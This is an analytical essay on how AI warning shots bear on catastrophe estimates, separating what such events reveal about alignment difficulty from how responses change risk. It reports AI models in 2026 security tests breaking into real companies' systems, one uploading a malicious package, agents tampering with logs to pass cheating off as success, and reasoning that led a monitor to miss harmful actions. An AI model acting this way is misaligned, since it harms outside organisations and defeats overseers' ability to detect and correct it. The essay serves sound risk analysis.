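# Separating what an AI warning shot reveals from what it changes in catastrophe estimates

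## Two ways a warning shot can bear on the risk of catastrophe

An AI warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people could learn from and respond to. According to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, the term entered the AI safety literature in a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. A typical example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails. Such an event can raise the estimated risk of catastrophe because it suggests that advanced AI is hard to control, but it can also lower the estimate because it may frighten people into making AI safer.

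In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how their answers would change if certain other events happened first. One of those events was a warning shot in which, by 2030, AI systems keep a substantial number of people from their money, from voting or from moving about freely. In a chart published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2024, extinction was more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it, so the upward push on the estimate seemed much stronger than the downward one.

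Will Aldred, who had read an online summary of the study, was surprised and asked why the experts seemed so confident. Aldred accepted that a warning shot probably implies a world in which AI is more dangerous, but thought it could also galvanise AI leaders, policymakers and the public, perhaps enough to lower the risk overall. Aldred found it very unclear how these two considerations would balance. FRI offered several possible explanations, including the very small sample, but a larger sample would not resolve the puzzle. A single estimate has to combine both considerations, and readers cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

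### The basic terms

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster by some date. Both the disaster and the date need to be specified, because two people with different estimates may have different events in mind. FRI used a strict definition, in which fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at some point before 2100 and AI is a proximate cause.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. It is a matter of degree, but for many purposes it is enough to treat it as either "hard" or "easy". Nobody can measure it directly, and informed people disagree about it. Carlsmith's best guess in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) was that complete success would be very difficult, especially if developers keep building systems they do not deeply understand.

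A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The probability of catastrophe (C) given a warning shot (W) is written P(C|W). McCaslin and colleagues give an example with invented numbers: if you learn that someone has had a vaccine, you should think them half as likely to catch the disease. Here the vaccine causes the reduction in risk. A conditional probability can also shift without a causal link. If you learn that the same person has been buying cough syrup, you should think them more likely to be ill, even though cough syrup doesn't cause the illness. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their experts' forecasts to be causal, and their interviewers did not probe for causes. An expert who doubled the estimate could therefore have been treating the warning shot as something that changes the risk, as evidence about the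 risk, or as some mixture of the two.

Writers also differ over what counts as a warning shot. The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines it as a global catastrophe that "indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a disaster about as final.) Under this common definition, every warning shot lowers the risk, which rules out Aldred's question when it should stay open. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book, but notes that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. According to AISafety.info, some people count any AI-caused event that inspires concern as a warning shot, while others require disastrous consequences such as mass death.

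Carlsmith defines warning shots as cases in which comparatively weak AI systems seek power in unintended ways, and people notice and correct this behaviour. A pandemic that terrorists started with an AI's help would not count under this definition, however alarming it was. For Aldred's question, it is best to define a warning shot without reference to its results, so that an event still counts if people respond badly or not at all.

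### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each thing that the cause affects. The one behind Aldred's question has four parts: alignment difficulty, the warning shot, the response and catastrophe. The response is whatever laboratories, governments and the public do because the warning shot occurred. Four arrows connect the parts:

- Alignment difficulty affects whether a warning shot happens. If alignment is hard, more systems misbehave, and some of them do so where people can see it.
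- Alignment difficulty affects whether catastrophe happens, since the same failure in a far more capable system could be beyond correcting.
- The warning shot prompts a response.
- The response changes the risk of catastrophe.

There is no arrow from the warning shot to alignment difficulty, because the event can change people's beliefs about how hard alignment is but not the difficulty itself. There is also no direct arrow from the warning shot to catastrophe, because the event affects the later risk only through what people do, or stop doing, in response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a severe pandemic that leaves society too busy coping with the harm to govern AI, while AI development continues at much the same pace.

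The evidential effect is the change in a catastrophe estimate due to what the warning shot reveals, leaving out the effects of any response to it. On the diagram, it runs from the warning shot back up to alignment difficulty, then down to catastrophe. The first step goes against the arrow, which is possible for an inference (a doctor reasons from a rash to a virus) but not for a cause. Alignment difficulty is a common cause of both events, which statisticians call a confounder, so the two would be correlated even if a warning shot changed nothing.

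The causal effect is how much the event's consequences change the risk, with alignment difficulty held fixed. It follows the arrows forward, from the warning shot to the response and from the response to catastrophe. Whether it raises or lowers the risk is uncertain. Aldred had in mind a response that lowers the risk, and many people expect one. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, which implies that a warning shot alone would leave the race mostly unchanged and under some conditions would speed it up.

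An incident from July 2026 drew comments of both kinds. OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people called this a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, treated it as evidence, asking what we should expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain one at this level. Others were more interested in what people would do next. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation and a plea from Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to take the incident as a warning not to make the models any smarter.

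Sceptics have raised two independent objections, which follow the same distinction. Some told ABC News that the outcome should not have been very surprising, given that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. If they are right, the incident is weak evidence about alignment. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objected to the response, arguing that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

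The evidential effect of a warning shot depends on what each observer already knew, but its causal effect is the same for every observer. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that from outside this felt like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. That employee learned little from the event, so it should have changed their catastrophe estimate very little. It could still have a large effect on the world, because that depends on how legislators, rival companies and the public react, and most of them had not known about such incidents.

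### A parallel from medicine

A transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, is a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but the attack is often a sign of disease in the heart or arteries, and it prompts the patient to see a doctor. In this analogy, the mini-stroke is the warning shot, the disease is alignment difficulty, treatment is the response, and a later, larger stroke is the catastrophe.

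Doctors have measured how much the response reduces risk. In *Long-Term Impact of Urgent Secondary Prevention After Transient Ischemic Attack*, Luengo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2021) followed patients in Oxfordshire, England, who had come to a clinic after a mini-stroke or minor stroke. In the first phase of the study, patients waited a median of 20 days from seeking help to getting their first prescription. In October 2004 the clinic began treating patients on the spot, and the median wait fell to one day. The risk of another stroke within 90 days fell from 10.3% to 2.1%.

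Patients in both phases had received the same bad news about their health and had broadly similar risk factors, but the speed of treatment changed. The gap between 10.3% and 2.1% is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of faster treatment with the disease held roughly fixed. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and in principle something else could have improved over those years. But among patients who bypassed the clinic, mostly by going to an emergency department, the rate of further strokes did not differ between the two phases.

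The evidential effect appears when the patients are compared with the whole population the study drew on, about 91,000 people. Of these, 1,278 sought help for a stroke or mini-stroke over five years, or roughly 0.07% in any 90 days. Even the patients treated within a day had a risk of 2.1%, about thirty times as high. Age explains part of the difference, since the 91,000 include young people, but much of it arises because people who have a mini-stroke are already ill.

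People who have had a mini-stroke can be at much higher risk of stroke even when the treatment it prompts works very well. Someone who compared only the 2.1% and 0.07% figures might conclude that the clinic was useless, or that patients would do better to ignore their symptoms. FRI's chart can be misread in the same way. An expert could expect a warning shot to prompt an excellent response and still double their catastrophe estimate on hearing of one, because what it revealed about alignment was bad enough to outweigh the benefit of the response.

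The parallel is weaker in two ways. Doctors know which drugs help after a mini-stroke, but nobody has tested whether any response to an AI warning shot prevents catastrophe. A clinic also sees hundreds of patients, so researchers can compare those who got treatment quickly with those who waited. We can observe AI in only one world, so estimates of both effects rest heavily on judgement.

### Who needs which number

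A forecaster who wants only to predict the outcome should use P(C|W), which includes both the bad news about alignment and the likely response to the warning shot. Similarly, an insurer setting a premium for someone who has had a mini-stroke considers both the disease and the treatment, and has no reason to separate them.

A decision-maker who can affect the warning shot, or what follows it, needs to know the causal effect of their choice. P(C|W) cannot express that effect, so statisticians use a separate notation, the do-operator. Suppose a company has had an alarming incident in private and is deciding whether to publish it. Alignment is equally hard whether or not the company publishes, so the bad news about alignment gives no reason to prefer either option, and the company should compare the responses that would follow. If it relied on P(C|W) and found that warning shots go with a doubled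 risk, it might wrongly conclude that keeping the incident quiet would make the world safer.

Legislators face this choice when they decide which incidents companies must report. Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents only if the incidents could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The July 2026 incident fell below that threshold, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. According to Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. Whether a lower threshold reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how people respond to the additional incidents reported.

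Preparing for warning shots raises the same issue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks which warning shots would matter to different key decision-makers, what emergency plan AI projects and the US government should have ready, and how researchers might create controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. These questions are about how to improve the response to an event, and estimating how frightening the event should be does not answer them.

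The evidential effect still matters to decision-makers because it affects how much they should spend on safety and what a response can achieve. As Carlsmith points out, a warning shot may bring more attention to alignment problems but not enough to solve them, especially if they are difficult. A government that has just learned that alignment is probably hard has more reason to act, but should be less confident that a modest research programme will be enough.

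## What a warning shot reveals about alignment difficulty

A warning shot is evidence that alignment is hard only if such an event is more probable when alignment is hard than when it is easy. The likelihood ratio is the event's probability if alignment is hard divided by its probability if alignment is easy. If the ratio is 1, the event gives no reason to favour either hypothesis, however frightening it was.

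Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that alignment is hard and a 60% probability that it is easy. The forecaster thinks a warning shot has a 60% chance of happening by a certain date if alignment is hard, and a 20% chance if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. (These numbers are made up to show the method.)

Now picture 1,000 possible worlds in these proportions. Alignment is hard in 400 of them, and a warning shot happens in 240 of those. Alignment is easy in the other 600, and a warning shot happens in 120. That makes 360 worlds with a warning shot, of which 240 are hard, so a forecaster who sees one should raise the probability of "hard" from 40% to 66.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the odds:

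odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The odds of "hard" against "easy" were 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 3 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is again a 66.7% probability of "hard".

Seeing no warning shot is also evidence. Alignment is hard in only 160 of the remaining 640 worlds, so the probability of "hard" falls to 25%. The forecaster has a 36% chance of ending up at 66.7% and a 64% chance of ending up at 25%, and the average of these two probabilities, weighted by those chances, is the original 40%. The weighted average always equals the starting probability, so anyone who would become more worried after a warning shot has to become a little less worried as time passes without one.

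In an essay written after the one on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith uses this rule to limit how much more worried people can expect to become. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 1%, but is sure that a serious incident is coming and that the first one will raise their estimate to 10%, should already be well above 1%.

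### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

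All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company called Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises had left the internet reachable.

The models reacted differently to the real systems they found. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. An internal research model got into one company's system, worked out that it was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database, while describing its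 surroundings as a simulation.

In early August, Meta confirmed a similar case, in which its Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, after the fictional company in an Irregular exercise turned out to share its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and Google does not consider the model's behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

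These events all count as warning shots, but well-informed readers could reasonably assign them quite different likelihood ratios when judging how much they reveal about alignment.

### How far people already expected the event

An event that was almost certain under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a forecaster had given these break-ins a 95% chance in a hard world and a 90% chance in an easy one, the break-ins would raise the probability of a hard world only from 40% to about 41%. The forecaster might be very alarmed by the news and still be right to barely update, because the 40% already accounted for the reasons for alarm.

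There was plenty of evidence for such an expectation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, as the news site The Decoder noted. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in its own models. One had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' login details without being asked to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) therefore concluded that the break-ins were not a new kind of failure, but that they had changed the company's view of how severe the consequences of the known kinds could be. Only the severity was new to Anthropic, while someone who had never heard of the earlier cases learned about both the behaviour and its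 severity, and so should have updated more.

The number of companies involved can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosures a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them to get 27, which raises the probability of "hard" from 40% to nearly 95%. Multiplying is correct only if the events are independent once we know how hard alignment is, and these were not. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports an Irregular spokesperson's statement that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as the incidents at other companies. One faulty set-up gave several models the same opportunity. The later disclosures still add some evidence, because they show that models from companies with different training methods took that opportunity, but they add far less than two more independent warnings would.

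### Misalignment or human error

The 60% and 20% in the example cover warning shots from any cause. Suppose the 60% consists of a 45% chance of a shot caused by misalignment and a 15% chance of one caused by human error, and the 20% consists of 5% and 15% respectively. Human error is then equally common in both kinds of world, so a shot caused by it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the forecaster's estimate at 40%. A shot caused by misalignment has a ratio of 9 and raises the estimate to 85.7%. A forecaster who knows only that a warning shot happened has to average over the two causes, which gives the 66.7% figure.

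Investigators' later findings can therefore matter more than the event itself. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. By September it had changed its mind and thought the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to try to finish the task even when this could cause harm).

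Most of the evidence for the change concerned Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, but during the incident the model had clearly treated what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise evidence that the system was real, but in context it explained that evidence away.

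In a second experiment, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, the share in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that it was connected to a live host on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route. If a false belief had fully explained the behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

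Human error and misalignment both contributed to these incidents. Anthropic thinks that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It is more useful, though, to take the open connection as given and compare what the models did with what a well-aligned model would have done. A reader who thinks that almost any model would have attacked after being told to hack and assured that nothing was real should use a ratio near 1, while a reader who thinks that a well-aligned model would have noticed and stopped should use a much higher one.

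Tests on other models give some support to the second reader, because models behaved differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates are less informative than the differences between models, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because a model that concluded it was in a simulation was this time correct.

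An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute also counts against a purely operational explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfigured connection cannot account for the incident.

There is less public evidence about the Meta and Google incidents. ABC7 San Francisco quoted Irregular as calling Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, with no escape from a secure environment and no sophisticated hacking. That describes how the model got out, but not why it then attacked a real company. The reporter Huo Jingnan called Meta's statement very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), and Meta told Fortune (2026)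 that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Google has a better argument because its model stopped. But Anthropic's research model also stopped, and when researchers reran that incident from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic's first explanation was much like Meta's and Google's, and it did not hold up after six weeks of closer study, so it is reasonable to give theirs only partial weight.

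### Whether anyone would have noticed

The update to 25% after no warning shot assumes that people would have known if one had happened. If they instead notice only half of all warning shots, whether alignment is hard or easy, the chance of seeing one is 30% in a hard world and 10% in an easy one. Seeing one is still three times as likely in a hard world, so the forecaster who sees one still raises the probability of "hard" to 66.7%. But hearing of no warning shot now lowers it only to about 34%. If nobody is looking, it stays at 40%.

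Detection was patchy in 2026. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's own first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records. A filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly good evidence that those records contain no other similar cases.

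Other reassurances are weaker. On 31 August METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. This should lower a reader's estimate a little, but Anthropic had also relied on an initial scan when it missed a case.

Searching also affects when the public hears about incidents. Much of the rush of news between July and September came from companies looking through their records after OpenAI's disclosure. One of Anthropic's incidents dates from January, others from April onwards, and Google's from May. A forecaster who assumes each incident happened when it was reported will mistake what was partly an increase in checking for an increase in misbehaviour.

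### Several messages in one event

The running example has only two hypotheses, but a real warning shot is also evidence about other things, such as timelines, the forecasts of how soon AI will reach some dangerous level of ability. In each run of Anthropic's incidents, a single model actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Someone who did not know that models could work for so long should expect powerful AI sooner. The hacking itself was less impressive, since Claude used basic techniques against weak defences. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which is stronger evidence of ability.

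Shorter timelines can raise a catastrophe estimate even if alignment is no harder than before, because researchers have less time to solve it. They can also make a warning shot weaker evidence that alignment is hard. A model has to be able to break into a real system before it can do so by mistake, so rapid progress in ability makes warning shots more likely whether alignment is easy or hard. A forecaster who learns that ability has jumped can attribute part of the warning shot to that jump, and less of it to alignment difficulty.

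The break-ins are also evidence about the people who test AI. Irregular and its clients left tests connected to the internet for months without realising it, and Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. But Anthropic went looking for incidents that nobody had reported, published what it found and then published a less flattering account of its own models. A forecaster could conclude that testers make more mistakes than expected, but that at least one company is more willing to find and admit them.

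Some of the details suggest that alignment is easier than the headline implies. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company released a version trained without these exercises, partly because its employees found that version much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. Researchers later trained a version with a wider set of such exercises. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

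If leaving out a known remedy caused part of the problem, the failure is less alarming than one that nobody knows how to fix. Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably deal with these particular failures, but it calls robustly aligning extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem. It also did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. A reader might reasonably raise their probability that alignment is hard on hearing about Mythos 5, then lower it somewhat after reading about the training, and still end up higher than they started.

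A forecaster does better to note separately what an event implies about alignment, timelines and testers, and then ask how each affects the risk. Tracking only whether alignment is "hard" or "easy" forces all of this into one number.

### Would the most dangerous systems hide?

The reasoning so far assumes that hard alignment makes visible failures more likely, but some people think the most dangerous systems would not fail visibly at all. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the objection as "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On this view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt to defeat humanity that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would therefore almost certainly come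 from a much less capable AI, and might show little about the more capable kind. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI.

We can test the objection by splitting the hard worlds into those where misaligned systems fail visibly and those where they behave well until it is too late. We'll assume that, of the 40% probability for "hard", 30 percentage points belong to visible failure and 10 to hidden failure, and that the chance of a warning shot is 75% in the first case and 15% in the second. The overall chance of a warning shot if alignment is hard is then still 60%, as in the running example.

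| Hypothesis | At the start | After a warning shot | After no warning shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, failures visible | 30% | 62.5% | 11.7% |
| Hard, failures hidden | 10% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| Easy | 60% | 33.3% | 75% |

The objection is partly right. Seeing a warning shot lowers the probability of hidden failure, and not seeing one raises it, even though the overall probability that alignment is hard then falls to 25%. A few years without a warning shot should therefore not reassure someone who mainly fears hidden failure.

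Showing that a warning shot is good news overall is much harder. In the table, a shot adds 32.5 points to visible failure and takes about 5.8 points from hidden failure. If the risk in easy worlds is small enough to ignore, the evidential effect lowers the catastrophe estimate only if hidden failure is more than five and a half times as dangerous as visible failure. Since no risk can exceed 100%, catastrophe would have to be less than about 18% likely in the worlds with visible failures. People who believe that alignment is hard rarely think those worlds are so safe. This result depends on the forecaster's starting judgement, since putting more weight on hidden failure would make it easier for the estimate to fall.

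The events of 2026 give the objection mixed support. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, which fits the objection's prediction that the failures people see come from models that are not hiding. In OpenAI's case, however, some agents did try to hide what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make cheating pass as success, but investigators found out. So there is at least some middle ground, where AI systems try to hide things but do it badly.

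The width of that middle ground matters a great deal. If systems get better at hiding gradually, people should catch many poor attempts first, and those would be warning shots about concealment. If the ability arrives suddenly, there may be few such warnings or none. The record alone cannot settle which is the case, because it contains only failed attempts.

A failure can also escape notice without any plan to hide it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that its answer was a private note its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the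 model knew its reasoning was misleading. Even so, the Mythos 5 incident was the most worrying of Anthropic's incidents, and this monitor would probably have missed it.

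## How the response to a warning shot changes the risk

A warning shot can make the world safer only through how people respond to it. They have to notice the event, attribute it to AI, and read it as a sign of worse to come. Then they have to act in time and do something that works. If any of these steps fails, the risk stays about the same, and a bad enough response can raise it.

### From noticing to a response that works

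Whether the public notices an event depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how serious it is technically. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it drew little attention outside computer security. In 2021 an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, damaged no equipment, but the company shut down its pipeline, drivers rushed to buy petrol and the White House stepped in. The AI intrusions of summer 2026 were more like the Ukrainian case because they disrupted few people's lives.

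Attribution gets harder when AI is only one possible cause. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and early accounts did not establish whether AI had played a part. A pandemic would be even harder to attribute, because a pathogen designed with an AI's help may look like a natural one. An AI company might find incriminating conversations if it had kept its records, but a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed rules on ten incidents, including a near miss in which the accused already knew some toxicology and nobody had confirmed that AI helped. In such a case, officials may respond too late if they wait for proof, and may wrongly blame AI if they don't.

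Even if people correctly attribute a disaster to AI, they may not expect worse to follow. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an AI disaster would usually lead to confusion, misattribution or gradual acceptance of the harm. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to save money and reduce suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the rest disagree about what it means.

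Experts can also struggle to agree on what a warning shot means. According to Elmore, AI safety researchers used to agree that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development, but when an Anthropic experiment found this behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. Anthropic's changing account of its 2026 incidents created a similar problem, because people who read only the July version, in which the company mostly blamed the test set-up, had little reason to expect worse.

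A response to an AI incident can be very limited. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 48 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, in which whoever was allegedly responsible had made an official public response. An acknowledgement counted, even if it did not explain what went wrong or include any step to prevent it from happening again.

An early warning shot leaves years to respond, but it is often less severe and easy to dismiss because the systems involved are weak. A later one is more convincing but leaves less time. Even a prompt and well-meant response can fail if the problem is too hard or the measures address the wrong part of it.

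All six links have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 26% chance of holding. At 90% each, the chance is about 53%.

The probability of each link depends on whether the earlier ones have held. An event that everyone notices and blames on AI is probably dramatic, which also makes action more likely. A forecaster who judges each link in isolation will miss this and underestimate the probability of the whole chain. A single chain also describes only one route to a good outcome, but there may be several warning shots and several groups that could respond to each.

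### Individual estimates from 2022

In October 2022 Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments were unlikely to respond well to an AI warning shot. Some readers replied with numbers. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that one or more warning shots would turn a future heading for catastrophe into a flourishing one, and broke it down like this:

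| Link | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People working on alignment, and their allies, have a good plan for it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan tips the outcome from catastrophe to flourishing | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

Lifland called the numbers quick and very rough, and thought 0.66% was fairly high for something that might make a difference to AI risk. Given a warning shot, the other three links multiply to just under 0.9%. That is roughly the share of the risk that a warning shot would remove, since the forecast assumes that catastrophe would otherwise happen. The last link, the chance that the plan works, lowers this share the most. If that chance were 50%, the share would be almost 9%.

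Thomas Larsen, commenting on the same post, was far more hopeful about the response. Larsen put an 80% chance on a warning shot leading people to spend more on alignment and be more careful about advancing AI capabilities, and a 70% chance on things going well after that response, which gives a 56% chance of both. But some of those worlds would have gone well anyway, so the share of the risk removed could be well below 56%, though it would have to be very far below to match Lifland's figure.

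Lifland's chain depends on one community having a plan and getting others to adopt it, while Larsen expected AI researchers to change course after seeing a failure. Alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah also placed their hopes mainly in AI companies and further technical work. Larsen's figure relied partly on OpenAI moving some of its roughly 100 capabilities researchers to join its roughly 30 alignment researchers. Another commenter, habryka, did not believe there were 30 and offered to bet against the 80%.

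In 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a third set of estimates, which allowed for responses that do harm. Bensinger imagined a world in which artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks) arrives in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well. In that world, Bensinger estimated, a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. Bensinger called these numbers unstable and did not want anyone to base a plan on them.

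When the chance of success starts low, doubling it leaves most of the risk in place. Someone who thinks things have a 1% chance of going well can expect a warning shot to double that chance and still put the risk of catastrophe at 98%. In another of Bensinger's scenarios, ten more years before such AI arrives would raise the chance of success from 10% to 20%. A response that delayed it by ten years would then cut the risk from 90% to 80%, or by about a ninth.

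These are three people's judgements, and all of them predate the events of 2026. Under a broad definition of a warning shot, Lifland's 75% is now 100%. Bensinger had in mind something as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly, or about 300 deaths. The 2026 intrusions fall far short of that.

### How people responded to earlier shocks

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that pushes an issue onto the political agenda a focusing event, but such events don't always change policy. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) tests whether US state legislators changed their positions after mass shootings. The researchers grouped the shootings by setting, motive and number of deaths, and found no statistically significant effect in any group, even for school shootings or those with nine or more deaths. They could have missed small effects, and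 American politicians had taken sides on guns long before the shootings. The result suggests that attention alone is not enough to change legislators' positions once an issue has become partisan, and AI may or may not become partisan.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the US regulator tightened its requirements for training and control rooms. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within the year. Construction of new reactors also stalled for decades, but only partly because of the accident. Utilities had already been cancelling orders for years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

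An earlier warning came in September 1977, when the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and its operators made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so no serious damage followed. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues about the problem, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the major accident there.

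Soares based his pessimism about governments on their response to COVID-19. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but two years into it the US government was still funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of the most dangerous federally funded research of this kind. Governments have also done surprisingly little about protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air, all of which would help against the next pandemic whatever its origin.

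Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought a sane government response to AI risk might still have about a 10% chance. Other commenters looked for cases where governments had succeeded. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that it is easy to ban something nobody much wants. Chemical weapons, for example, are not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. A great many people want advanced AI, so nuclear weapons are a better comparison in that respect. Many states had reasons to want them, and they still spread slowly. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and had the power to pressure smaller countries.

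### Lucky escapes and false comfort

Most AI warning shots so far have done little damage, so research on near misses is especially relevant. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to success. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not, because the risk felt lower to them.

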